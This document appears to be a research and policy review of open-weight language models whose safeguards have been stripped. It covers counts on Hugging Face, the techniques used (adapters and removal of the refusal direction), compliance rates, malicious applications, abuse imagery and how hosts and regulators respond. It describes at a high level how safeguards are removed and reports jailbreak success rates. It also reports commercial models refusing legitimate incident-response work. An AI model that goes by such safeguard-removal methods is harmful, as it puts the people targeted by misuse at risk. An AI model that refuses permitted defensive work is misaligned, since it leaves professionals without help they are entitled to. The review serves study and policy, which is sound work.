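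Two news outlets have published simpler counts. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* counted models stripped by editing the refusal direction out of their weights. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, gave a figure for models carrying any of three tags that people use for stripped models, but did not explain the counting method.

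| Source | Period covered | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | To July 2025 | Models judged uncensored, including copies | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | To September 2025 | Repositories matching keywords | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Originals and compressed copies | 11,635 |
| NPR | May 2026 | Models stripped by one technique | Over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with any of three tags | More than 6,500 |

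### Why the numbers disagree

The July 2025 total is higher than the September 2025 total, and the two latest figures are the lowest. Each count used a different definition, so the lower figures don't mean that stripped models are disappearing.

Whether copies are counted affects the totals most. About 75 percent of Lin and colleagues' models were compressed versions of other models. Removing them leaves roughly 2,950, fairly close to 10a Labs' 3,471 originals, although the two surveys cover different periods. A figure in the low thousands is the better estimate of how many times people have stripped a model, but a count of the places that offer a stripped model should include the copies.

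Lin and colleagues also counted models that never had safeguards. Their most downloaded "uncensored" model is the original Mistral 7B, which Mistral released without any moderation. Three of Mistral's own releases account for 42.5 million downloads in their data, almost as many as the 43.1 million that Sokhansanj recorded for all 8,608 repositories. Lin and colleagues' average of 15,461 downloads per model implies a total of about 179 million, but much of that is ordinary use of unmodified models.

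Sokhansanj's list is also too broad because it includes models tagged for role-play. A model built to play characters in a story may still refuse dangerous requests.

Growth over time is safer to measure with figures from one source. NPR's 6,000 models are up from about 600 of the same type in 2024. 10a Labs found that people published about 89 original stripped models per month before November 2025 and about 338 per month afterwards. An automated removal tool came out around that time, and people used it for more than half of the new originals in early 2026.

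### Producers, copiers and downloads

10a Labs found at least 1,055 accounts that had published original stripped models, and 61 percent of them had published only one. Copying was far more concentrated, with three accounts making 52 percent of all compressed copies. Only 24 percent of the accounts that published originals also made compressed copies.

Each original had 2.4 compressed copies on average, but the number varied widely by producer. Other accounts had made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 originals, or more than nine each. The remaining originals averaged about two.

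Making many copies doesn't necessarily show an interest in stripped models. One of the three busiest copiers has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, and only 6 percent of them are stripped. Another, however, picked models whose names or descriptions contained words such as "uncensored".

Sokhansanj's best-known figure on concentration differs between the paper's abstract and its body. The abstract attributes over 60 percent of downloads to the top 5 percent of accounts, while the body attributes 60.6 percent to the top five accounts. Five percent of the 1,303 accounts would be about 65, and the top 20 alone had 85.8 percent of downloads. 10a Labs, citing the same study, wrongly reported the figure as a share of models. The top 20 accounts by downloads hosted 54 percent of the repositories.

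The two studies also seem to differ on how much compressed copies matter. 10a Labs argues that few developers can use a stripped model until someone has compressed it and put it where software can easily load it. In Sokhansanj's data, compressed models were 47.5 percent of repositories but only 10.1 percent of downloads. The 10.1 percent is probably too low, because Sokhansanj also attributes 21.5 percent of all downloads to a single account, which is the largest producer of compressed copies in 10a Labs' survey.

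### How the makers changed the models

Adapters are a common way to remove a model's safeguards. Lin and colleagues found 1,620 models with safeguards removed by training or fine-tuning, and the descriptions of 562 named the method. Of those, 358 used LoRA adapters, another 134 used a version of LoRA that needs less memory, and only 39 involved training all the weights. The other 1,058 had no stated method, and some of them may have had an adapter merged into their weights.

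Another 744 models were each a blend of existing models, at least one of which was already uncensored. Makers had uncensored 548 more by permanently removing the refusal direction. That technique has since become more common than the others on Hugging Face, according to research from an American counterterrorism centre cited by NPR.

### What stripped models will answer

Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models and 5 unmodified ones on 50 prompts, using GPT-5 to label whether each model had complied at least partly. On a sample of 300 answers, these labels almost always matched Sokhansanj's. The modified models complied 80.0 percent of the time and the unmodified ones 19.2 percent. The preprint of *Uncensored AI in the Wild* gave a lower figure for the modified models, 74.1 percent, which people still quote.

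The selection of those 20 models favoured large and recent ones, so they were not a random sample. Some prompts also tested compliance with Chinese regulations. One asked for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty, which few people outside the Chinese government would call unsafe. The 80 percent figure is therefore a better measure of willingness to answer restricted requests than of danger.

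Lin and colleagues got a similar result with 55 prompts and a cruder test, which counted an answer as compliant if it contained none of 227 standard refusal phrases. Their uncensored models complied 69.3 percent of the time, and the censored ones 23.1 percent.

Both studies found that stripped models were less likely to produce bigotry than some other kinds of harmful content. In Lin and colleagues' tests, the uncensored models answered 89 percent of requests for malware but only 53 percent of those for hate, insults or violence. In Sokhansanj's tests, compliance rose least for prompts that invited prejudice.

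Sokhansanj suggests that people who strip refusals from models don't prioritize bias. Another possible reason is that removing refusals doesn't change what a model will assert. If asked to explain why women make poor leaders, a stripped model may dispute the premise, which Sokhansanj's test would count as not complying. Siu and colleagues' laboratory results suggest that the effect varies between models, since steering models not to refuse made one much more prejudiced and hardly affected another.

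### Willing models and hostile models

The developer of one removal tool told Stokel-Walker that stripping only "turns a model into an answering machine". That fairly describes many stripped models, but some makers go further.

Lin and colleagues sorted the datasets behind these models into two groups. The first contained ordinary conversations with the refusals and moral objections removed, which should teach a model to answer anything. The second contained harmful material, which could also teach a model to be hostile. Among the models with listed training data, 183 were trained on the first kind and 454 on the second.

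But the number of hostile models is probably far below 454. Lin and colleagues counted erotica as harmful material, and the most common specialised purpose in the makers' descriptions was adults-only role-play, with erotic, dark or self-harm themes. The descriptions of only 238 models, about 2 percent of the total, mentioned hateful or insulting speech. Some of these models may just write insults on request, but a maker who wanted to spread a hostile model might leave its purpose out of the description.

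Neither study tested whether the models gave hostile answers to ordinary questions, which is how Betley and colleagues detected emergent misalignment. Nobody knows how many models on public sites have a harmful disposition.

### Why uploads and downloads don't measure harm

A count of uploads measures how many files people have made available. It gives the same weight to every stripped model, although many of the files are near-duplicates, some have hardly any users, and the models differ in how much damage they could help with. The most common size in Sokhansanj's data was about 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good home computer. Some newer models are far more capable. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, a recent open-weight model, and found that it wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12 percent of attempts.

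Download counts are a little more informative, but Hugging Face doesn't publish how many people they represent. The counts can overstate the number of users, because a person who runs a model on rented computers may download it again each time a new machine starts. They can also miss users. Sokhansanj found no download figures for 837 repositories, and a copy that one person passes to another isn't counted. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models they studied were also available on at least one of five other sites, whose downloads Hugging Face doesn't record.

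Even an exact count of users would not show why people use stripped models. Companies use them to test their defences, researchers use them in experiments, and many people want them for erotic fiction. The number of downloads also can't set even a rough limit on the harm, because one download by a competent criminal could do more damage than a thousand by hobbyists.

### Applications built on stripped models

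Applications show more about use because their makers have to say what they are for. Lin and colleagues looked at websites that advertised uncensored AI and identified the models behind 65 of them. Of these sites, 52 ran at least one model that the researchers classed as uncensored. Adults-only role-play was the most common service, offered by 37 sites, while 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code.

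One of the role-play services had over 14,000 active users. It ran two stripped models under new names, which hid where they came from. At least 183 accounts on its discussion server said they had paid for a subscription, at prices from about $20 to $100 a month. The service hosted user-written scenarios, and Lin and colleagues cite reports that some involved the sexual abuse of children. The operators banned such scenarios and began removing them, but some users got around the ban by having an adult character play a child.

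The harm in this case came from the scenarios users wrote and a model that would follow them. There is no sign in the available evidence that anyone had trained the models to favour child abuse. A mainstream model would probably have refused the same scenario more often, so stripping out refusals still mattered.

The two surveys of GitHub, a site where people share software, differ on how many applications are malicious. Lin and colleagues had two specialists review the candidates by hand. They found 229 applications that used uncensored models and classed 14, or 6 percent, as malicious. 10a Labs found 1,643 such applications and classed 411, or 25 percent, as malicious, using an unchecked AI classifier.

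The definition probably explains much of the gap. 10a Labs counted hacking, fraud, malware and any content that depends on the lack of safeguards. It listed 257 cybersecurity tools, 9 malware generators and 92 applications for adults-only role-play or stories. These total 358, so even if all of them were malicious, at least 53 of the 411 must have been something else. Lin and colleagues' 14 were all for adults-only role-play or storytelling. One of them imitates Adolf Hitler, but the category also covers erotic fiction, which some people would not call malicious.

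Both figures describe what someone built, and many of these applications may have few users. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars between them, or seven each. (A star is a public bookmark, so it is only a rough sign of interest.)

The hacking tools are the closest thing to a test of whether a plain prompt would have been enough. According to 10a Labs, they ran existing stripped models, which were already willing to answer, and their malicious purpose came from written instructions, connections to other software and the design of the interface. Nobody had trained the models further for crime. One developer had published both a hacking assistant and a malware generator built this way on the same stripped model.

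Criminal forums show a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Lin and colleagues collected 16,106 posts from three forums and found 32 about uncensored models. Twenty advertised applications, and in the others, experienced users explained how to build a private substitute for the criminal chatbots on sale. The posts are good evidence that some criminals want such models, but they don't show how many crimes the models have helped with, or whether the criminals could have committed those crimes without them.

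### An adapter trained on Hitler's writings

Lin and colleagues' clearest example of an extremist outlook is a free application that imitates Hitler. Its maker used LoRA to train a small open-weight model on Hitler's speeches, books and letters. This differs from removing refusals because the training data itself contains the ideology.

Lin and colleagues gave the application 192 prompts about Hitler and racial hatred. It answered nearly all of them, and its replies averaged about 4 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5. Two safety-trained models refused over 90 percent of the same prompts and scored about 1.

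This comparison can't show what the adapter did, because the underlying model was already on Lin and colleagues' list of uncensored models and might have answered most of the prompts without it. Testing the same model with and without the adapter would have shown its effect. The prompts were also openly hateful, so the result doesn't show whether the application's ideology appears in answers about unrelated topics, such as cooking.

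A written instruction to a larger model might have produced a more convincing imitation. This model has only 410 million parameters, about one twentieth of the most common size in Sokhansanj's survey, and larger models were trained on far more text about Hitler than one person could put in a training set. The maker could have asked a stripped model to play the character. But Paschalides and colleagues found that adapters moved models further toward a political position than instructions did, so the adapter may have made the ideology stronger or more consistent. Lin and colleagues don't report any effect on the application's users.

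### Image generators

All three surveys focus on text generators, but the evidence of harm is stronger for image generators. According to the International AI Safety Report, modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. That finding covers every kind of modification, so it doesn't show what share of the material involves adapters.

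Sokhansanj left out image generators because they tend to be much smaller than language models, which makes them easier to alter and run at home. The surveys of language models therefore don't cover an area where misuse is already common.

Adults are also targets of this misuse. In June 2026, Transformer, the publication that ran Stokel-Walker's article, reported that Hugging Face was hosting tools for making fake nude images of senior American politicians.

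Generated images can be harmful in themselves. A fake nude can humiliate the person it depicts as soon as someone shares it, whereas instructions for a crime do damage only if someone follows them.

A plain prompt can sometimes produce abusive images too. NPR notes that people have used popular chatbots to make deepfake child abuse material despite the chatbots' safeguards. But few models have learned what a given private individual looks like, and a written description won't reproduce a particular face. An adapter trained on photographs of that person can, which adds an ability the original model lacked.

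### Terrorism and extremist groups

There is little public evidence of extremist groups tuning their own language models. The closest example in the surveys is the Hitler application, which Lin and colleagues don't connect to any group.

There is some evidence that individual extremists use stripped models. NPR, citing the non-profit Counter Extremism Project, describes a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research the explosives needed to destroy Trump Tower. The claim doesn't specify which model the person used or how it was altered, and NPR doesn't report that an attack followed. The person already held extremist views and seems to have needed only a model that would answer questions, not one with extremist values of its own.

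Such a person may not have needed a stripped model either. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* describes tests in which Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, sent more than 130 models hundreds of requests that someone planning an attack might make. Three in five models failed the tests. Some prompts began by stating that the user was a terrorist who wanted to cause mass harm.

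The standard was strict, since a model could fail by giving one complete and specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. The test also did not measure whether the answers would have worked. Still, unless many of the failing models were stripped ones, the result suggests that a determined person could often get at least some help simply by asking.

Samuel Hunter, a researcher at the American counterterrorism centre, worries more about models encouraging people than about models giving them information. He told NPR that some models stripped of their refusals responded enthusiastically to plans for a bomb, which could push an isolated person further. The enthusiasm may come from ordinary training rather than a harmful disposition. Developers train chatbots to be friendly and supportive, and a model that no longer refuses may treat a bomb plot like any other project. If so, removing refusals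 could make a model encourage violence even though nobody had trained it on extremist material.

The lack of documented cases could mean that extremist groups rarely tune models, perhaps because prompting gives them most of what they want. Costello and colleagues, for example, got the standard GPT-4o to argue for conspiracy theories by instructing it to. The groups could also be sharing adapters in private chats, where these surveys would not have found them.

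## What hosts, developers and governments do about it

A site that hosts models can delete a harmful module, and the developer of the underlying model can limit who gets the weights. Governments can impose duties on the site, the developer or whoever made the module. There is a fair amount of public information about what hosts, developers and governments have done, but little evidence of whether it worked.

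### What Hugging Face removes

*Hugging Face Content Policy*, on ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms, covers the rules in force in August 2026. Before uploading a model, users had to take steps to minimise the risk that anyone could use it to generate pro-terror or child sexual exploitation material. ConductAtlas labels this a duty for Australian users. The policy also restricted content designed to damage systems, gain unauthorised access to them or generate malicious code. Clear violations were "subject to immediate action", as ConductAtlas quotes the policy, and Hugging Face could remove the content or close the account.

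Much of this depends on what a model was designed to do. Stokel-Walker points out that someone who removes a model's safeguards hasn't necessarily designed it for crime.

In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a stripped version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. A month later, the same maker still had another stripped GLM-5.3 on the site. Users had to accept conditions to download its files, and the maker claimed the model refused only 7.5 percent of harmful requests. Other makers were still marketing models for cyberattacks, and one said its model had been tested at writing ransomware. Hugging Face did not respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one such model and not the others.

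Several of the models still on Hugging Face were described as made for attacks, like those it removed. The company may have a rule that allows unrestricted models but bans those made for attacks. If so, it enforces the rule unevenly, perhaps acting only when someone complains. Otherwise, it must be using some other rule.

A maker can also get around a rule about stated purpose by changing the title. The rule would still make such models harder for a novice to find, but the file would be just as dangerous. GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* policy, which covers violent extremist content among other things, lets reviewers consider more than stated purpose, including how a project is configured and marketed, what its documentation contains, which sites it links to and what help its maintainers give. These criteria suit the hacking tools that 10a Labs found, which got their malicious purpose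 from written instructions and an interface.

### A takedown over a model's character

Hugging Face has removed at least one model because of its harmful disposition. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) describes how the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained an open language model on over 130 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, a notorious source of far-right abuse. Kilcher let the chatbot post there more than 30,000 times, then uploaded the model to Hugging Face in 2022.

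A graduate student tried it on four harmless tweets. One reply was a single racial slur, and another answered a sentence about climate change with an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Such hostile replies to ordinary input indicate a harmful disposition.

Hugging Face had no content policy for this kind of case. Its chief executive first offered to leave the model up if Kilcher added warnings and turned off one-click use. The staff later blocked access completely. One user objected that "a model is a tool", and people could have used this one for research on detecting abuse.

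The case shows that a host can judge a model by its behaviour, but this model was unusually easy to judge. Kilcher had publicised it in a video subtitled "This is the Worst AI Ever", and its hostility appeared within a few tries. A module with a subtle slant on one subject would probably have attracted no attention.

### Where removed models go

Users can move a banned model to another site. In May 2025, Civitai, a site for sharing image generators, announced a ban on models of real people after pressure from payment processors. It gave uploaders a short period before removing the models. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, other users organised on the chat service Discord to copy the models and re-uploaded them to Hugging Face.

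The advance notice helped them, so a sudden ban might have removed more models. Some Civitai users may also never have followed the models elsewhere, and nobody seems to have counted them. Still, the episode shows that a ban on one site can't remove a module that a determined group wants to keep.

### Licences

Many developers publish an acceptable use policy with a model, often as part of its licence. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) explains that developers also train their models to follow these policies. It gives the example of Llama 2, where the risks Meta wanted preference training to reduce, such as terrorism, hateful content and unqualified medical advice, match the policy in the licence.

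With a closed model, the developer can also watch for violations and close accounts. With an open-weight model, it has only the model's training, which a steering module can undo, and the threat of legal action, which does little to deter an anonymous person in another country. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* adds that many parties in several jurisdictions often modify the same open-weight model, which makes it hard to establish who is responsible for a harm.

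Licences probably influence companies that have lawyers and a reputation to protect. They have not prevented people from publishing thousands of models stripped of their safeguards, although nobody knows how many there would be without licences. Gorwa and Veale regard the use of licences to moderate model-sharing sites as inventive but possibly unsustainable.

### Staged release

In a staged release, the developer gives people partial access, watches what they do, and decides later whether to publish the weights. Until it publishes them, it can still withdraw or replace the model. In April 2025, outsiders found that a new version of GPT-4o was excessively sycophantic and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. As *Open Technical Problems* notes, OpenAI couldn't do the same with the larger gpt-oss model, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3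 million times a month.

There is some evidence that limiting access to a model has some benefit. In spring 2026, Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model, which could write sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, only to trusted defenders. They used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that within five months Zhipu, a Chinese company, had released a model with similar abilities and weak safeguards. Simple techniques got past those safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of Anthropic's simulated tests.

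Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so it has a commercial interest in this comparison. But if its account is right, restricting Mythos gave defenders a head start of several months but did not stop the capability from spreading.

A head start helps defenders less against harmful dispositions than against software flaws. Defenders can patch a flaw in a browser before attackers find it, but no equivalent patch would protect the public from a hostile or deceitful chatbot. A developer could still use the extra time to test how easily someone can push its model toward hostility.

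### Tracing altered models

Provenance tracking means recording where a model came from and what people did to it. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists tools for tracing harmful models among its priorities for open-weight safety.

After someone discovers a tainted adapter, a host could use such tools to find the models that others had built from it, including those with the adapter merged into their weights, and warn the people who downloaded them. At present, tracing which models were built from which relies heavily on makers' own descriptions. The role-play service that Lin and colleagues studied had renamed its stripped models.

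Tracing doesn't prevent anyone from running a module at home. It might discourage makers who fear being identified, but there seems to be no study of whether it does.

### How the EU treats people who modify a model

The EU's AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider". In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission (2025) explains that when someone develops a model and uploads it to another organisation's site, the provider is the developer, not the site. Gorwa and Veale had already argued that model-sharing sites fell into a gap between EU-style rules for online platforms and those for AI.

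The EU AI Act can apply to an upload even if it is free and its maker lives outside the EU. But the Act covers only supply "in the course of a commercial activity", so a hobbyist who shares an adapter for fun may not count as a provider.

People who modify someone else's model become providers only if they cause "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk", according to the guidelines as quoted by the business news site PYMNTS. The law firm Freshfields says the Commission assumes such a change when the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. If the modifier can't find or estimate the original amount, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model classed as posing systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model.

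artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives the same one-third rule. The EU revised the Act's implementation in 2026, but the main changes described in ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* concern other matters. They delay some duties, simplify others for small organisations, and tighten the restrictions on AI-generated child abuse material and sexual deepfakes made without consent.

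### Why a cheap module falls far below the threshold

Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *PALETTE*, adapted a model of about 7 billion parameters on one consumer graphics card within minutes. A card of that kind performs at most about $3 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second. If the work took ten minutes, it used no more than

$3 \times 10^{14} \times 600 = 1.8 \times 10^{17}$

operations. The lower of the two fallback thresholds is

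$\frac{1}{3} \times 10^{23} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{22}$

which is about 185,000 times as many. The card would have to run at full speed for three and a half years to reach it, and for about 350 years to reach the higher threshold.

Using the original model's real training figure makes little difference. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* lists the Commission's examples of small models, which took between $7.5 \times 10^{22}$ and $6.5 \times 10^{23}$ operations to train. A third of the smallest figure is still about 140,000 times the adapter's total.

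Most steering vectors involve no training at all, and a decoding-time module may not count as a modification in the first place.

The amount of computing used to train a model is a reasonable rough guide to its capability, which is mainly how the Commission uses it. It reveals little about the model's values, because these can be changed with very little computing. Graham and colleagues shifted GPT-4.1's politics with 50 short answers.

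The one-third figure may leave some room for discretion. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reports that significant changes are assessed case by case, with the one-third rule as a general presumption, and that few current modifications should reach the threshold. Under case-by-case assessment, a regulator might argue that removing a leading model's safeguards with little compute had significantly increased its systemic risk.

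That argument would be much harder to make about a small model trained to be hateful. Under the Act, systemic risks are specific to models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones, so an 8-billion-parameter extremist chatbot would not qualify. Even a modifier who becomes a provider has duties only for the modification, according to *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS.

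The Act puts far more pressure on the original developer. A company can't escape the systemic-risk category by pointing to its safeguards, because the Commission considers that the model still poses the risk. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to inspect models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million. These powers could push developers to test how their models behave after tampering, but wouldn't affect open weights that people already have.

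### The United States, Britain and China

In the United States, the debate has been about whether to restrict open-weight models at all. TechRadar's *In a twist of irony* describes how a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face intensified that debate. An American ban would have limited reach because Chinese companies develop many of the strongest open-weight models, including GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, and people around the world already have copies.

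Experts from all three countries have at least agreed on what to study. Contributors to the *Singapore Consensus* of July 2026 included the UK AI Security Institute, American AI companies, and Chinese universities and companies. They recommend that developers test a model before release by retraining it for harm, filter its training data, and work on reliable ways to remove dangerous skills from it. They also want more research on how society can withstand misuse, because prevention can't be relied on once the weights are public.

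Bengio and colleagues present this as a scientific agenda rather than a policy, and it binds nobody. They consider the science on child abuse imagery comparatively mature. The main obstacles there are that common standards are lacking and companies have not adopted existing tools.

### The case for unrestricted models

People who defend unrestricted models argue that removing refusals only makes a model answer, and that the user remains responsible for the questions. According to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Chinese-language report on Stokel-Walker's findings, the developer of one removal tool believes most of the demand comes from legitimate research. This is hard to check from download counts.

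There is better evidence that refusals can get in a professional's way. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems. Boudier (2026) recounts in *Be Ready Before the Attack* that the company first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but this failed. The company told The Stack, a technology news site, that the models' guardrails could not "distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Hugging Face's security team then ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on the company's own computers to go through more than 17,000 log entries.

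Hugging Face makes its money from open models, but this is still a good example of why defenders need them. It is weaker support for models with their safeguards removed, since nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone had removed GLM 5.2's.

Open weights also have benefits that have little to do with refusals. They let outsiders study, without permission, models nearly as capable as the best ones, as they did with DeepSeek R1, and they keep control of AI from being concentrated in a few companies. *Open Technical Problems*, which is mostly about the dangers of open weights, describes both as advantages.

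### The case against distributing them

Critics mostly accept that a skilled criminal could strip a model's safeguards without help, but they object to offering the stripped model to everyone else. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that removing safeguards yourself is different from distributing such models on a mass scale. He also accepts that security professionals can use them for defence. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the possible benefits don't outweigh the risks, and points out that makers lose control of a model once they release it.

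The gap that Woodward describes may be closing. Removing a model's safeguards used to take time and deep expertise, but NPR reports that it has recently become far easier. If almost anyone can now do it, a host achieves less by deleting the modified models, and the critics' argument applies more to the removal tools than to the models.

### Judging the added harm

Both sides are partly arguing about marginal risk, the harm a model or module makes possible beyond what people could do with existing tools. The size of that risk depends heavily on whether one considers a single file or a whole policy.

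Suppose 1,000 people want a stripped model for a harmful purpose, 200 of them could make one themselves, and there are 50 interchangeable copies online. Deleting one copy stops nobody because 49 remain, but deleting all 50 could stop as many as 800 people. A host that assessed each file separately would therefore never find a reason to remove one. The benefit of removing them all shrinks if easier tools let more people make their own, or if another site keeps the copies.

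For harmful capabilities, researchers can estimate marginal risk with uplift studies, which measure how much a model increases what a would-be attacker can do. They have to choose carefully what to compare the model with. Simple techniques already get past GLM-5.3's safeguards most of the time, so a copy with those safeguards removed mainly saves an attacker some effort, and most of the added risk came from the original release.

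Someone who wants a model to promote harmful values can often use a written instruction instead of a steering module, like the instructions in Costello and colleagues' experiments. A module can increase the harm if it makes the model's slant stronger or sustains it through long conversations, but the increase is probably modest for a propagandist who already has a model that follows such instructions.

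Someone who unknowingly installs a tainted module, by contrast, would otherwise have used an honest one, so all the harm from the hidden disposition is additional. An adapter that secretly gives a medical chatbot contempt for some of its patients adds harm even though extremists can already prompt other models to be hateful. An uplift study would miss this harm because it measures what a willing attacker gains. Researchers would instead have to compare people who used the tainted module with people who used a clean one, as Kirk and colleagues did with warm and cold versions of a chatbot.

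The usual arguments for stripped models also don't apply as well to hostile ones. A security analyst may need a model that answers questions about malware, but hardly anyone except a researcher needs one that produces racial abuse unprompted. A host could reasonably allow stripped models and remove hostile ones.

### Loosening safeguards for verified professionals

Andrew Arditi, whose research on the refusal direction made the most popular stripping technique possible, told Stokel-Walker he felt "a bit torn" about the dispute. According to 何, Arditi wants research on ways to let people customise a model without removing all its safeguards.

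Tan and colleagues built something close to this. In their scheme, a company that runs a model checks a professional's credentials, then loads an adapter that relaxes refusals in that person's field. A vaccine researcher could get answers about a dangerous virus but would still get refusals in other fields. The adapter stays on the company's servers, so the user can only send messages to the model.

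To make one, they search for a version of the refusal direction that affects the authorised subject as much as possible and other subjects as little as possible. They then train an adapter to reproduce that effect while leaving the model's activations unchanged on everything else. A company can add several adapters together for someone who works in more than one field.

The table gives refusal rates in percent for Llama-3.1-8B. The first three columns of results come from expert-level questions on subjects related to weapons and hacking, and the last from openly harmful requests of other kinds.

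| Authorised subject | Chemistry | Biology | Cybersecurity | Other harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4 | 93.3 | 98.0 | 99.3 |
| Chemistry | 7.2 | 75.2 | 98.7 | 97.7 |
| Biology | 87.7 | 10.1 | 97.5 | 95.4 |
| Cybersecurity | 93.5 | 85.4 | 2.9 | 85.2 |

The adapters reduced refusals in the intended subject and left general ability almost unchanged. They were also much more precise than an earlier steering method, which was supposed to affect only chemistry but also cut refusal rates to 46.1 percent in biology and 49.6 percent in cybersecurity.

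But the adapters still weakened refusals outside their own subjects. With the chemistry adapter, the model failed to refuse about a quarter of the biology questions, up from 7 percent before. With the cybersecurity adapter, it failed to refuse 14.8 percent of other harmful requests, up from 0.7 percent. A company using this scheme would also give a verified security analyst some help with violence and hate, unless it added a separate filter.

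The scheme also depends on keeping the adapters secret and checking credentials well. A leaked adapter would let people remove safeguards from any copy of the model it was made for. With an open-weight model, anyone can bypass the checks by making their own adapter.

It therefore works best for closed models, where it could address one of the strongest complaints about refusals. Hugging Face's security team might have been able to use a commercial model after the break-in if the provider had verified them beforehand. They would still have had to send records of the attack to another company.
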